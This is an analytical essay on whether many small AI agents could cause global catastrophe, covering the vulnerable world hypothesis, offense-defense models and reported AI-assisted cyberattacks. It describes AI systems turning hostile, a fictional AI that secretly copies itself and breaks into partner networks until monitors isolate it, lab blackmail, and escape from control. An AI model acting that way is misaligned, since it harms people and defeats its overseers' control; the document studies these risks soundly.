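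Joy has a mixed record as a forecaster. He thought the breakthrough needed for "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020. This is a reason to be careful about dates, though it doesn't refute the argument about knowledge and replication.

Writing in 2026, Amodei quotes Joy at length and argues that the world has been fairly safe so far because large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, which rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and patience. There are rare exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

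AI could break this link. If anyone can rent a system with an expert's abilities, a "disturbed loner" gets the expert's skill without the years of training, or the career and the restraint that tend to come with them. In Sotos's terms, AI would raise E and P together. Suppose that 10,000 specialists could carry out some attack, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying it in a given year. The world should expect one attempt in a thousand years. Then suppose that AI gives the same ability to 100 million people, who each have a one-in-a-million chance. The world should expect a hundred attempts a year. The number of capable people has risen 10,000-fold and the number of attempts 100,000-fold. (These figures are invented too.)

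Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, that bad actors may not use the ability even if they have it. A biological attack may infect the attacker, it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it may take months of patient work that most of them can't manage. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change and ideological terrorists, like the hijackers of 11 September 2001, do plan for a long time. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk of a major one is serious over a few years and millions of people.

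That seems a fair reading of the evidence, which is weak because nobody can measure how many people would take up an opportunity that hasn't existed. The objection does suggest P may be much lower for slow, unglamorous methods than for quick ones. But an AI agent that does the months of work itself would remove the need for patience, one of the obstacles Amodei lists.

Amodei's argument is a problem for fragmentation even if every AI agent does exactly what its owner wants. A hundred agents with a hundred owners are only as safe as the worst owner, unless the agents refuse some orders.

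### The missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson wasn't convinced that the world is moving in this direction. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he noted that many people in technology say it is getting easier for small groups to do great damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

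Hanson's post quotes two others who had found no clear upward trend either. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, had plotted an index of the killing power of weapons through history, which rises faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But he found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon have about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

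This is the best evidence available against the pessimists. If killing power per dollar has stayed roughly flat since the rifle, then C in the threshold model hasn't been falling much, and history doesn't support the example's yearly halving. Even a huge rise in what humanity as a whole can destroy needn't extend to small actors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. That increase came from nuclear weapons, which, as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had.

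But the same evidence shows how much depended on particular obstacles. Uranium is hard to enrich, and large teams are hard to assemble and keep secret. AI agents could do some of a support team's work, such as planning, calculations and purchasing. Greater numbers alone wouldn't make uranium easier to enrich, although the agents might discover a better way to do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a burst of AI-driven research could bring new weapons quickly and make people more likely to use them. If so, the past century's trend is a poor guide to the next decade.

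Looking for a trend may also be a mistake, because the hypothesis predicts a jump in harm at an unknown time. In the easy-nukes story, the harm done by lone individuals would have stayed flat until the week somebody worked out how to make the bomb. A flat record therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is weaker because it is hard to say what record would refute it.

Hanson's more general worry was that, as lawyers say, "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme but unlikely scenarios can seem to justify more government, while others, such as a world government that falls into the wrong hands, can seem to justify less. He doubted that anyone could weigh one kind against the other. This is mainly an objection to basing policy on the hypothesis, and it doesn't bear much on whether someone with few resources could cause a catastrophe.

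### Does a safe record show a safe urn?

A simpler objection is that nobody has drawn a black ball in thousands of years of inventing things, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose people have drawn a thousand major technologies, all safe, and that each draw is independent. If 0.3 per cent of the balls were black, a thousand safe draws in a row would still happen about 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians wouldn't normally rule out that rate. At the same rate, the next thousand draws would have a 95 per cent chance of including a black ball.

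Nielsen considers a version of the objection that if some trivial arrangement of ordinary matter could destroy the world, it should have arisen by chance already. He replies that chance has produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, whereas a person who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones.

His illustration is an imaginary planet whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating, under a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, but magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Somebody who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole landscape alight. Until then, the inhabitants could have learned nothing about the danger from their long and peaceful history. The example shows only that such a world is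 possible, not that Earth is one.

Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". On this view, capabilities that make civilization's destruction nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even with policing and governance as limited as they are now. He says he implicitly believed this hypothesis for most of his life, and he treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range with many positions in between.

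Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn comparison because drawing from an urn is random, while technology develops step by step from what people already know, and engineers can often see some way ahead. A good enough map of possible technologies might show where the black balls are before anyone reaches them. Ćirković adds that luck is notoriously hard to prove, which counts against Bostrom's explanation that civilization has survived so far by luck. If he is right that research has this structure, the calculation with a thousand independent draws isn't reliable. The next draws could be safer than the earlier ones because people can see what's coming, or more dangerous because research is moving into more powerful fields.

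Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and says only that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Hanson's critique doesn't refute that modest position. So nobody can currently promise that agents' small holdings will stay below the threshold cost, though it hasn't been shown that they will rise above it.

### Does the apocalyptic residual include AI agents?

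Bostrom's argument depends on someone being willing to act. He defines the semi-anarchic default condition by a "recognizably human distribution of motives", and infers that for almost any outcome, a few people in any large population will want it, whether out of hatred, delusion, revenge or even curiosity. This inference may not carry over to AI agents, because, as Nielsen points out, a phrase like "diverse motivations" might have no clear meaning for beings very different from humans.

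The residual carries over most easily through the agents' owners, regardless of the agents' own motives. If one person in a million would destroy civilization, and a million people each have an obedient agent, on average one of those agents belongs to such a person.

Ćirković stresses, however, that the residual's membership changes, and says that researchers have paid little attention to what puts someone in it. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant part of it. The proposal is plausible but hardly tested, since his main illustration is a scientist in a novel who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. If it is right, political changes could raise or lower P a good deal even if the technology stayed the same.

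AI agents might also have destructive aims of their own. Amodei expects some fraction of AI systems' strange behaviours to be coherent, persistent and harmful, and compares this with the fraction of humans who do severe harm. He imagines a system deciding it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else, or taking a moral idea it has read about to a murderous extreme. These are conjectures, and they go far beyond the blackmail seen in laboratory tests.

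A catastrophe may not need a destructive aim. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to escape human control if something sets it off. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction. Sotos defines P just as broadly, to include ineptitude and bad design along with hatred. That definition suits AI agents better than the apocalyptic residual because it depends only on how often an agent would trigger the act, not on why.

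Part of Bostrom's definition fits AI agents badly. Members of the residual would act "even at high cost to themselves", unlike people whom the fear of prison or death would stop. An agent that runs as many copies may be indifferent to losing one, so it isn't clear what "high cost" would mean for it, and it could be impossible to deter without being fanatical.

The probability that each actor causes a catastrophe (P) can matter as much as the number of actors. Sotos calculates that a single superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilization each year would add as much danger as 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each. If there were already that many capable people, he argues, the superintelligence would be a secondary concern, and it would be better to focus on making the dangerous tools safer. But his calculation adds only one machine, whereas a base model can run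 as millions of agents. If the model also teaches people the skills they lacked, it increases the number of capable people too.

Copies of one base model also vary less than people do. In a large enough group of people, somebody is almost certain to be willing to act. If each of the hundred agents in year 2 independently had a 1 per cent chance of being willing, the chance that at least one was willing would be 63 per cent. If they all ran on one base model instead, and there was a 1 per cent chance that its training had made every copy willing and a 99 per cent chance that it had made none willing, the chance that at least one was willing would be only 1 per cent, but in that case all hundred would be willing at once.

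Real agents would probably fall somewhere in between. They might share a base model but have different owners and instructions, and Amodei notes that models can show different personalities in different circumstances. For an act that takes only one willing agent, a shared base model may be safer than a hundred separate ones. A shared model is more dangerous for acts that take hundreds of attackers, such as bombing many cities, or when people are counting on the other ninety-nine agents to defend them.

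## What happens to defence when it is divided too?

If one agent in a hundred turns hostile, the other ninety-nine hold 99 per cent of the resources, and the ratio formula counts all of that as defence against the attacker. This overstates the defenders' strength. Ninety-nine agents that each guard their own servers are weaker than a single defender with the same total resources, because the attacker can target whichever of them has left something open.

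How much those openings matter depends partly on how much attackers and defenders spend. The offense-defense balance is how easy an attack is compared with defending against it, for a given kind of attack and given actors. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled two very different conflicts in simple terms and found that the balance changed in both as the two sides spent more. One standard definition, by contrast, treats the balance as a fixed ratio: if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, it needs $6 million to overcome $2 million.

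### Gaps first, then full cover

Their simplest example is a wall along a border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War depended on that gap. France might have done better if both countries had been able to spend twice as much.

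The model of an invasion works the same way. A defender who can't tell where the attack will come spreads its troops evenly along the front, while the attacker masses at a few points. The attacker has to outnumber the defenders at a point to break through, but only so many troops can usefully fight there. Suppose the front has ten points, the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage, and at most one unit fits at each point. With equal armies of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, the force that gets through is 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0 units respectively. Small armies leave the defender's line thin enough to break through, but once the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker can't fit enough troops at any of them to succeed.

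Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It is quite unlike the ratio formula, in which doubling everyone's resources changes nothing.

### The software model

The other conflict is a search for flaws in software. An attacker wants a "zero day", a flaw that the program's developers and users don't know about, and anyone who wants the program to be safe is trying to find the same flaws and fix them. Let V be the total number of flaws, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The number of usable flaws the attacker can expect is

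min(V, A) × (V − min(V, D)) / V

The first part is how many flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Fraction the defender missed | Usable flaws expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

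The same formula gives the effort an attack requires. When a defender puts in 2 units of effort, an attacker needs 1.25 units to expect to find one usable flaw. The attacker needs 2 units against a defender's 5, 5 against 8, and 10 against 9. If the defender puts in more than 9, no amount of attacking effort is enough, because fewer than one flaw remains on average. A contest success function in ratio form never gives defenders this kind of security.

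In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and each unit of effort yields as much as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions and found that the basic pattern held. But real programs keep changing, so defenders win in the long run only if they can find most of the flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

When they wrote, the evidence suggested that defenders were still far from that point. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that an attacker is unlikely to have found a given flaw that a defender finds, so fixing it does little to disarm attackers. The most sophisticated study then available, from the research organisation RAND, also supported this view, but not conclusively. In the model, this happens when effort is low, because both sides have explored so little of the program that their discoveries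 hardly overlap.

### Ten agents, one of them hostile

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing flaws as a single defender. Many separate agents may not cooperate as much as this assumes. The paper doesn't extend the model to divided defenders, but doing so is easy.

Suppose that ten agents all use the same program, which has ten flaws. Each agent can find one flaw, and one agent is hostile. If the nine others search different parts of the program and share what they find, they fix nine flaws, and the hostile agent's flaw has a 10 per cent chance of still working. If they search at random and then share, they will often find the same flaws. Each has a 90 per cent chance of missing the hostile agent's flaw, so the chance that all nine miss it is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. If they don't share, and each fixes only the flaw it finds itself, the hostile agent's flaw has a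 90 per cent chance of working against any one of them.

The agents, budgets and flaws are the same in all three cases. Whether dividing resources this way protects anyone depends on what the nine do with their findings.

Splitting the same ten units of effort more finely makes the difference larger. The table shows the chance that a defender fixes a flaw before the one hostile agent finds it.

| Number of agents | Divided search, shared findings | Random search, shared findings | No sharing |
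|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 61% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 1% |

With two agents, there is only one defender, and it has nobody to share with. With a hundred, defence is almost complete if the defenders organise the search but almost absent if each relies on itself. Division also weakens the attacker, since one agent in a hundred finds only a tenth of a flaw on average. But if the same fraction of agents turns hostile, there will be ten times as many attackers, which cancels that gain.

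Sharing also makes growth start to help the defenders sooner. As all ten agents' budgets grow together, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws first rises and then falls. Without sharing, it peaks at 2.5, when each agent has 5 units. With a divided search and full sharing, it peaks at about 0.28, when each agent has 0.56 units, and reaches zero at 1.1 units. Agents that don't share therefore need about nine times the budget of agents that do before further growth makes them safer. If the ability to find flaws grew as fast as the world's AI compute, at 3.3-fold a year, a ninefold increase would take a little under two years, though new software would add flaws in the meantime.

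Sharing works so well here because anyone can copy a software fix. Pooling troops doesn't help in a simple model where nine countries each have one unit of troops and a border with ten points. Each country can put a tenth of a unit at every point, and an attacker with one unit gets 0.8 through. If the nine merge their armies, they have nine units to guard ninety points, which is still a tenth of a unit per point, so the same 0.8 gets through. Reserves that could move quickly to the breach would help, but the model leaves them out. People can copy warnings and vaccine designs too, but not guards or hospital beds.

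A fix also helps only agents that run the same program, so those with different software would gain little from one another's discoveries. Sharing software makes those discoveries much more useful, but it also exposes every agent to any flaw they all miss. If nobody knows which of the ten is hostile, warning everyone also reveals the flaw to the attacker before slower agents have fixed it.

Using one base model for all the searching would have mixed effects. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, and they suggest that highly optimised search tools may overlap more than human searchers do. If the overlap were complete, a hostile copy of the model would find only the flaw that every other copy had already found and fixed, so it would have nothing to use even if the defenders shared nothing. But against an attacker with a different model,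 the nine defenders would have fixed only one flaw between them, and the attacker could expect 0.9 usable flaws, the same as if they had shared nothing.

### When defence doesn't catch up

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern, though it can arise without them. They picture a target as a set of points that an attacker might use.

- Local defense superiority: where the defender covers a point as fully as possible, the attacker achieves almost nothing there.
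- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender covers every point that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to succeed somewhere, because it has covered some point much better than the defender has.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, but a significant amount if it succeeds at even one.

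Dividing defence threatens saturation most directly. A hundred small defenders may together have enough capacity to cover every point, yet leave some uncovered because none of them considers those points its job.

Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition even with a single defender. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. On average, 9 per cent of the missiles get through, which is 0.9 missiles if the attacker fires ten. If the attacker fires a hundred and the ship fires two hundred interceptors, 9 get through, so growth on both sides helps only the attacker. The ship can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors at each missile, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets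 in turn, but they say this is far from certain.

The missile case is a better guide than the software case to acts where one success is enough for disaster. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result doesn't show that more spending by everyone would eventually make people safe from such attacks. Their general model also covers only one round of conflict. They expect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they hadn't explored this in depth. The question matters for contagious diseases, which do most of their harm after the first round.

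### One weak domain

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum analysis written partly with AI, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) ask whether AI systems that do what their owners intend could protect people from hostile systems capable of taking over the world. Their "single domain theorem" holds that the entire defence fails if attack beats defence in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover. For example, defenders who had fixed every flaw in their software could still die of an engineered disease.

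Calling this a "theorem" somewhat overstates it, because it follows almost directly from the meaning of "sufficient". The difficult question is whether any single domain is sufficient. But the claim does identify a weakness in the usual recommendation, also made in the analysis, to layer several imperfect defences so that each covers gaps in the others (the "Swiss cheese" model).

Layers of defence help only when an attack has to pass through them. Three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks let through one in a thousand. If ten domains each had three such layers, an attacker who tried all ten would have about a 1 per cent chance of success. But if one domain had only a single layer, which stopped half of all attacks, the attacker could go straight there and have a 50 per cent chance, however well the other nine were defended.

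The claim is about takeover, but it applies at least as well to global harm, which an attacker has to achieve only once.

Monitoring for new diseases is a particular problem for divided defenders. Each agent has good reason to protect its own servers and money, but disease monitoring protects everybody, so each agent would prefer that somebody else paid for it. As a result, it may get the least attention of any domain even though it needs the most.

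Otto and SammyDMartin offer a table of judgements about which domains favour attack at present. They call these speculative.

| Domain | Their judgement | An uncertainty that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Whether detection can outpace the creation of pathogens |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | How quickly defenders adopt better protection |
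| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Whether true information prevails over false |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Whether AI advisers can reliably spot manipulation |
| Physical defence | Depends on the context | How fast defenders can detect and respond |
| Control of parts of the economy | Uncertain | How little money an attacker needs |

These entries are not based on measurements, and others disagree with some of them. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, for instance, Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to help defence more than attack in computer security, because it is good at detection and struggles with deception. In a reply to comments on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, one of its authors concluded that there was no consensus and that people should consider both outcomes.

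The analysis includes an invented case in which layered defences work. An AI that manages logistics passes its safety tests, then secretly copies itself into other systems and breaks into partner companies' warehouse controls. A security team notices odd traffic between networks, and a separate monitor detects unusual use of computing power. Staff at a crisis centre connect the two warnings and isolate the AI before it can go further.

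The case is fictional, so it isn't evidence that such a defence would succeed, but it does show what one would require. Someone has to be able to see across networks that belong to different companies, and someone needs the authority to cut one of them off, but fragmentation doesn't provide either.

Another commenter recommended Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* for its treatment of nuclear weapons. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of what people can.) Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for any limit based on what agents own, because an agent that could seize control of existing warheads, or trick people into launching them, could cause far more destruction than it could pay for. Only the defences around the weapons would prevent this.

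### Defenders who have to obey the law

Otto and SammyDMartin also point out that attackers can break the law, while AI systems that serve law-abiding owners can't. A hostile agent can steal money, blackmail people and spread to any server it can break into. A defender that finds the hostile agent on a stranger's server may have no right to remove it. They suggest that LeCun's good AI might therefore not be allowed to stop the bad one.

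The paper considers five legal forms that a defensive AI could take. A private security company may protect its clients' systems, but may have few legal options outside those systems. Police have wider powers, but only inside their own territory and only once somebody has broken a law, so they could do nothing about an AI that gained power entirely by legal persuasion. An army can act abroad, but risks starting a war. A secret service can sometimes act outside other countries' laws, but discovery could also lead to escalation. An AI that had taken over the functions of a state could do whatever its constitution permitted, and would be the most dangerous of the five if it went wrong.

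Most agents in a fragmented world would resemble the private company. Few would have broader powers, since a country doesn't usually want a thousand independent police forces or armies. Giving defenders enough legal power to remove their handicap would therefore concentrate power in some of them, which fragmentation is supposed to avoid.

The handicap may be smaller than it sounds. Law-abiding defenders can raise money openly, hire people, work with the authorities and expect the public to believe them, while an outlaw has to hide. The law also generally lets agents fix flaws in their own software, warn one another and develop vaccines. It obstructs them mainly when they want to strike first or enter somebody else's system. Otto and SammyDMartin don't estimate the size of the handicap or say which side would have the overall advantage.

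### Has technology ever changed the balance?

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *The Offense Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies tend to help attack and defence about equally, which would make these worries less pressing. He points to a graph of the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. It fluctuates widely but has almost no long-run trend, even though people went from fighting with swords and horses to fighting with tanks and aircraft. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, but he sees no matching rise in biological attacks. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

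In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that deaths in war don't measure the balance. Theory predicts more wars when attack has the advantage, but wars may last longer and kill more people when defence has it, as the First World War did. Deaths could therefore stay steady while the balance changed a lot. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and they show a different trend. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 per cent.

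A commenter on Tabarrok's essay raised another problem with the measure. If attack became much easier, people might stop building things that others could capture or destroy. Most of the damage would then be things that never got built, which a count of deaths would miss.

O'Keefe also argues that a long-run average is little help to whoever loses in the short run. Stronger neighbours have conquered or wiped out many societies, and later improvements in defence didn't bring them back. An AI would need an advantage over humans only for long enough to make its victory permanent.

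The balance between attack and defence might be stable because an attacker who invents a new weapon can expect others to copy it, and so has to develop a defence as well. O'Keefe answers that an AI might choose weapons that can't hurt it. If it poisoned the atmosphere, humans would need sealed shelters to survive, while an AI that no longer relied on human labour might carry on much as before. The people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual don't need a defence either, because they are willing to die.

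O'Keefe's last argument is that the worst wars have become deadlier. In the same graph, he finds no conflict before 1600 that killed more than 100 people per 100,000, and several in every century since. A commenter replied that this may reflect the size of wars more than the power of weapons. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population, but England was too small for those deaths to add much to the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet. This seems a strong reply on the historical point, but it also raises another danger, because fighting that once stayed local can now happen everywhere at once.

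Tabarrok's graph is still useful evidence against the assumption that each new weapon makes the world deadlier. It is much less informative about a technology that would let a single agent do global harm. Nuclear arsenals gave a few states the means to do such harm during the Cold War, but this barely shows on the graph, because unused weapons don't add to a count of deaths.

### There is no single balance

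This debate is difficult partly because there may be no single offense-defense balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance only for a particular aim, kind of conflict and set of actors. Napoleon's army, for example, had a much greater advantage against Austria and Prussia than it had against Russia in the same period. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) describes how his armies moved fast through Austria and Prussia because they could live off rich farmland. Russia was poorer and more thinly farmed, so in 1812 he needed long supply columns, which slowed him down and made it harder to force a decisive battle.

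AI agents would probably differ at least as much. The same tool could strengthen a large company that searches its code for flaws every day and endanger a small hospital that rarely updates its software. A defensive technology can also make an attack more attractive. A state that could reliably vaccinate its own people would have less to fear from releasing a pathogen abroad. Whether AI "favours defence" therefore depends on who is defending and against what.

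### Why a partial improvement might make things worse

Bressler and colleagues argue that not every shift towards defence would be welcome. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The attacker's chance of winning rises with offensive advantage. The loser disappears, and the winner never needs arms again.

An example with invented numbers shows why states might fight when staying armed in peacetime is expensive. Each state has an income of 1 a year and spends 0.2 of it on arms. The two also split benefits worth 0.4 a year, so peace is worth 1.0 a year to each, and next year counts for 90 per cent as much as this year. The winner of a war would get all the shared benefits and territory worth 0.5 a year, and would pay war costs equivalent to 0.3 a year. Attacking is better than peace if the chance of victory is above 63 per cent. If peace required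 no arms, the chance would have to be above 76 per cent.

When defence has a large advantage, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, and both states do well. As attack gets easier, each has to spend more to keep the peace, until peace breaks down. If attack gets easier still, welfare, meaning what each state can expect to receive over time, rises again, forming a U shape with the worst outcomes in the middle. Extra arms help most when attack and defence are evenly matched, because the larger army then tends to win. When striking first nearly decides the war, a slightly bigger army adds little, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end sooner instead of turning into stalemates.

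Bressler and colleagues find the pattern in Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century while none could hold much territory. Peace came only after three successive leaders used new weapons and better organisation to unite the country. In China, the Qin ruler ended a similar period by conquering everyone else in nine years. Bressler and colleagues urge caution about such cases, noting that a strong advantage for defence is still best, that uniting by agreement is better than conquest, and that leaders have often started wars they expected to be quick but that lasted for years.

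If something similar held for AI agents, defences that improved only partway could leave them with heavy security costs and longer conflicts. But the upturn at the far end of the U comes largely from one state absorbing the other, so it offers little to people who want power to stay divided. The model also has only two states, so it leaves out third parties who might join against an aggressor, and the case for fragmentation relies on them.

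The model also doesn't fit an attack that nobody wins, such as a pandemic, because it would leave no victor who could stop spending on arms. Bressler and colleagues do show that if war is destructive enough, neither state attacks even when it is certain to win. This is one way nuclear weapons can keep the peace, but it works only on attackers who care about the destruction.

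## What can one small actor do to computer systems now?

Computer security has the best evidence on threshold costs, because attackers have used AI agents against real targets since at least 2025, and AI and security companies have published accounts of what happened. These accounts cover very different achievements, from finding a flaw in a program, which is research, to breaching an organisation, which means getting into its systems and stealing or damaging something. Neither comes close to global harm, so we can't infer the cost of causing a catastrophe from the cost of finding a flaw.

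### What a flaw costs

The lowest price quoted for finding a flaw is $50. It comes from the headline of a blog post, *Claude Mythos*, about a discovery by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The figure is second-hand, and it could mislead even if it's accurate, because whoever pays for a search also pays for the attempts that fail. If each attempt costs $50 and one in four hundred finds a serious flaw, each serious flaw costs $20,000 on average.

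Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a firmer figure, for an attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer prove a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate to become a US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years. One Anthropic researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, used a group of Mythos Preview agents to study it. The researcher mostly managed the project, while the agents read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's usage prices.

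The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. A computer that does a billion steps a second would take under five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger keys remained impractical to break. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no working system.

Another project, which cost about the same, attacked AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs an impossibly large amount of data. The model took about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct. Checking could slow honest researchers more than criminals, who can often just try an attack and see whether it works.

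A hundred thousand dollars is a lot of money for most individuals but not for a successful criminal gang. An outsider with that budget still might have been unable to buy the same work, because Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But if open-weight models are six or seven months behind on cyber skills, as Barry estimates, anyone should be able to download models about as good as Mythos Preview for free by around the end of 2026.

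Using a flaw can also take far less effort than finding it. Anthropic mentions SIKE, a candidate in an earlier US competition, which turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Once somebody publishes such a method, anyone with a laptop can use it.

Criminals are already using AI for this kind of research. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day attack tool that the company believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it early and may have prevented the attack.

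### Flaws in the mathematics everyone uses

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced discoveries that may matter more than HAWK. They said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every program that relies on it, however carefully written.

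The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they intended.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat from the flaws. On the same day, the NSA issued its own notice describing them as a serious danger to systems that keep sensitive information secret. Both statements could be true if few attackers could exploit the flaws soon. But the companies haven't named the affected algorithms or published their methods, so nobody outside can work out a threshold cost.

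For now, secrecy is much of what keeps attackers from learning about these weaknesses. If an attack turned out to need little compute, anyone who learned it could use it against a large part of the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, but they point out that laboratories outside the United States do research too. Their statement doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third group would probably find them too.

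### Breaking into organisations

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from organisations and extort money from them. The agent gave advice and also carried out operations on the victims' networks. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the campaign hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. A single $500,000 payment would have covered the cost of five projects like the attack on HAWK.

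More resources don't always bring more success. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, a Chinese state-backed group used Claude a few months later to try to break into about 30 companies and succeeded with only a few. AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt. The group may have chosen harder targets than the extortionist did, so comparing the two campaigns doesn't show how much state backing helps.

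The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours of work for a human professional. BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried four similar networks would have a 76 per cent chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent. That figure is probably too high for well-defended companies, whose staff may notice a failed attempt and block the next one, but stronger models have appeared since the test.

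By September 2026, attackers were working faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group that broke into one organisation's cloud systems and then used AI agents to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials. Planning, building and running this campaign took less than six hours. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, AI is letting attackers work on a scale more typical of larger, better-funded groups, such as those with state backing.

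Google said at the time that it hadn't seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but ten weeks later it had. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Greg Otto, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that looked for flaws, wrote attacks and carried them out with no human involved at any stage. It apparently targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. The attack left obvious traces and its known targets were modest, but it didn't need the human labour that had limited how many attacks a small group could run.

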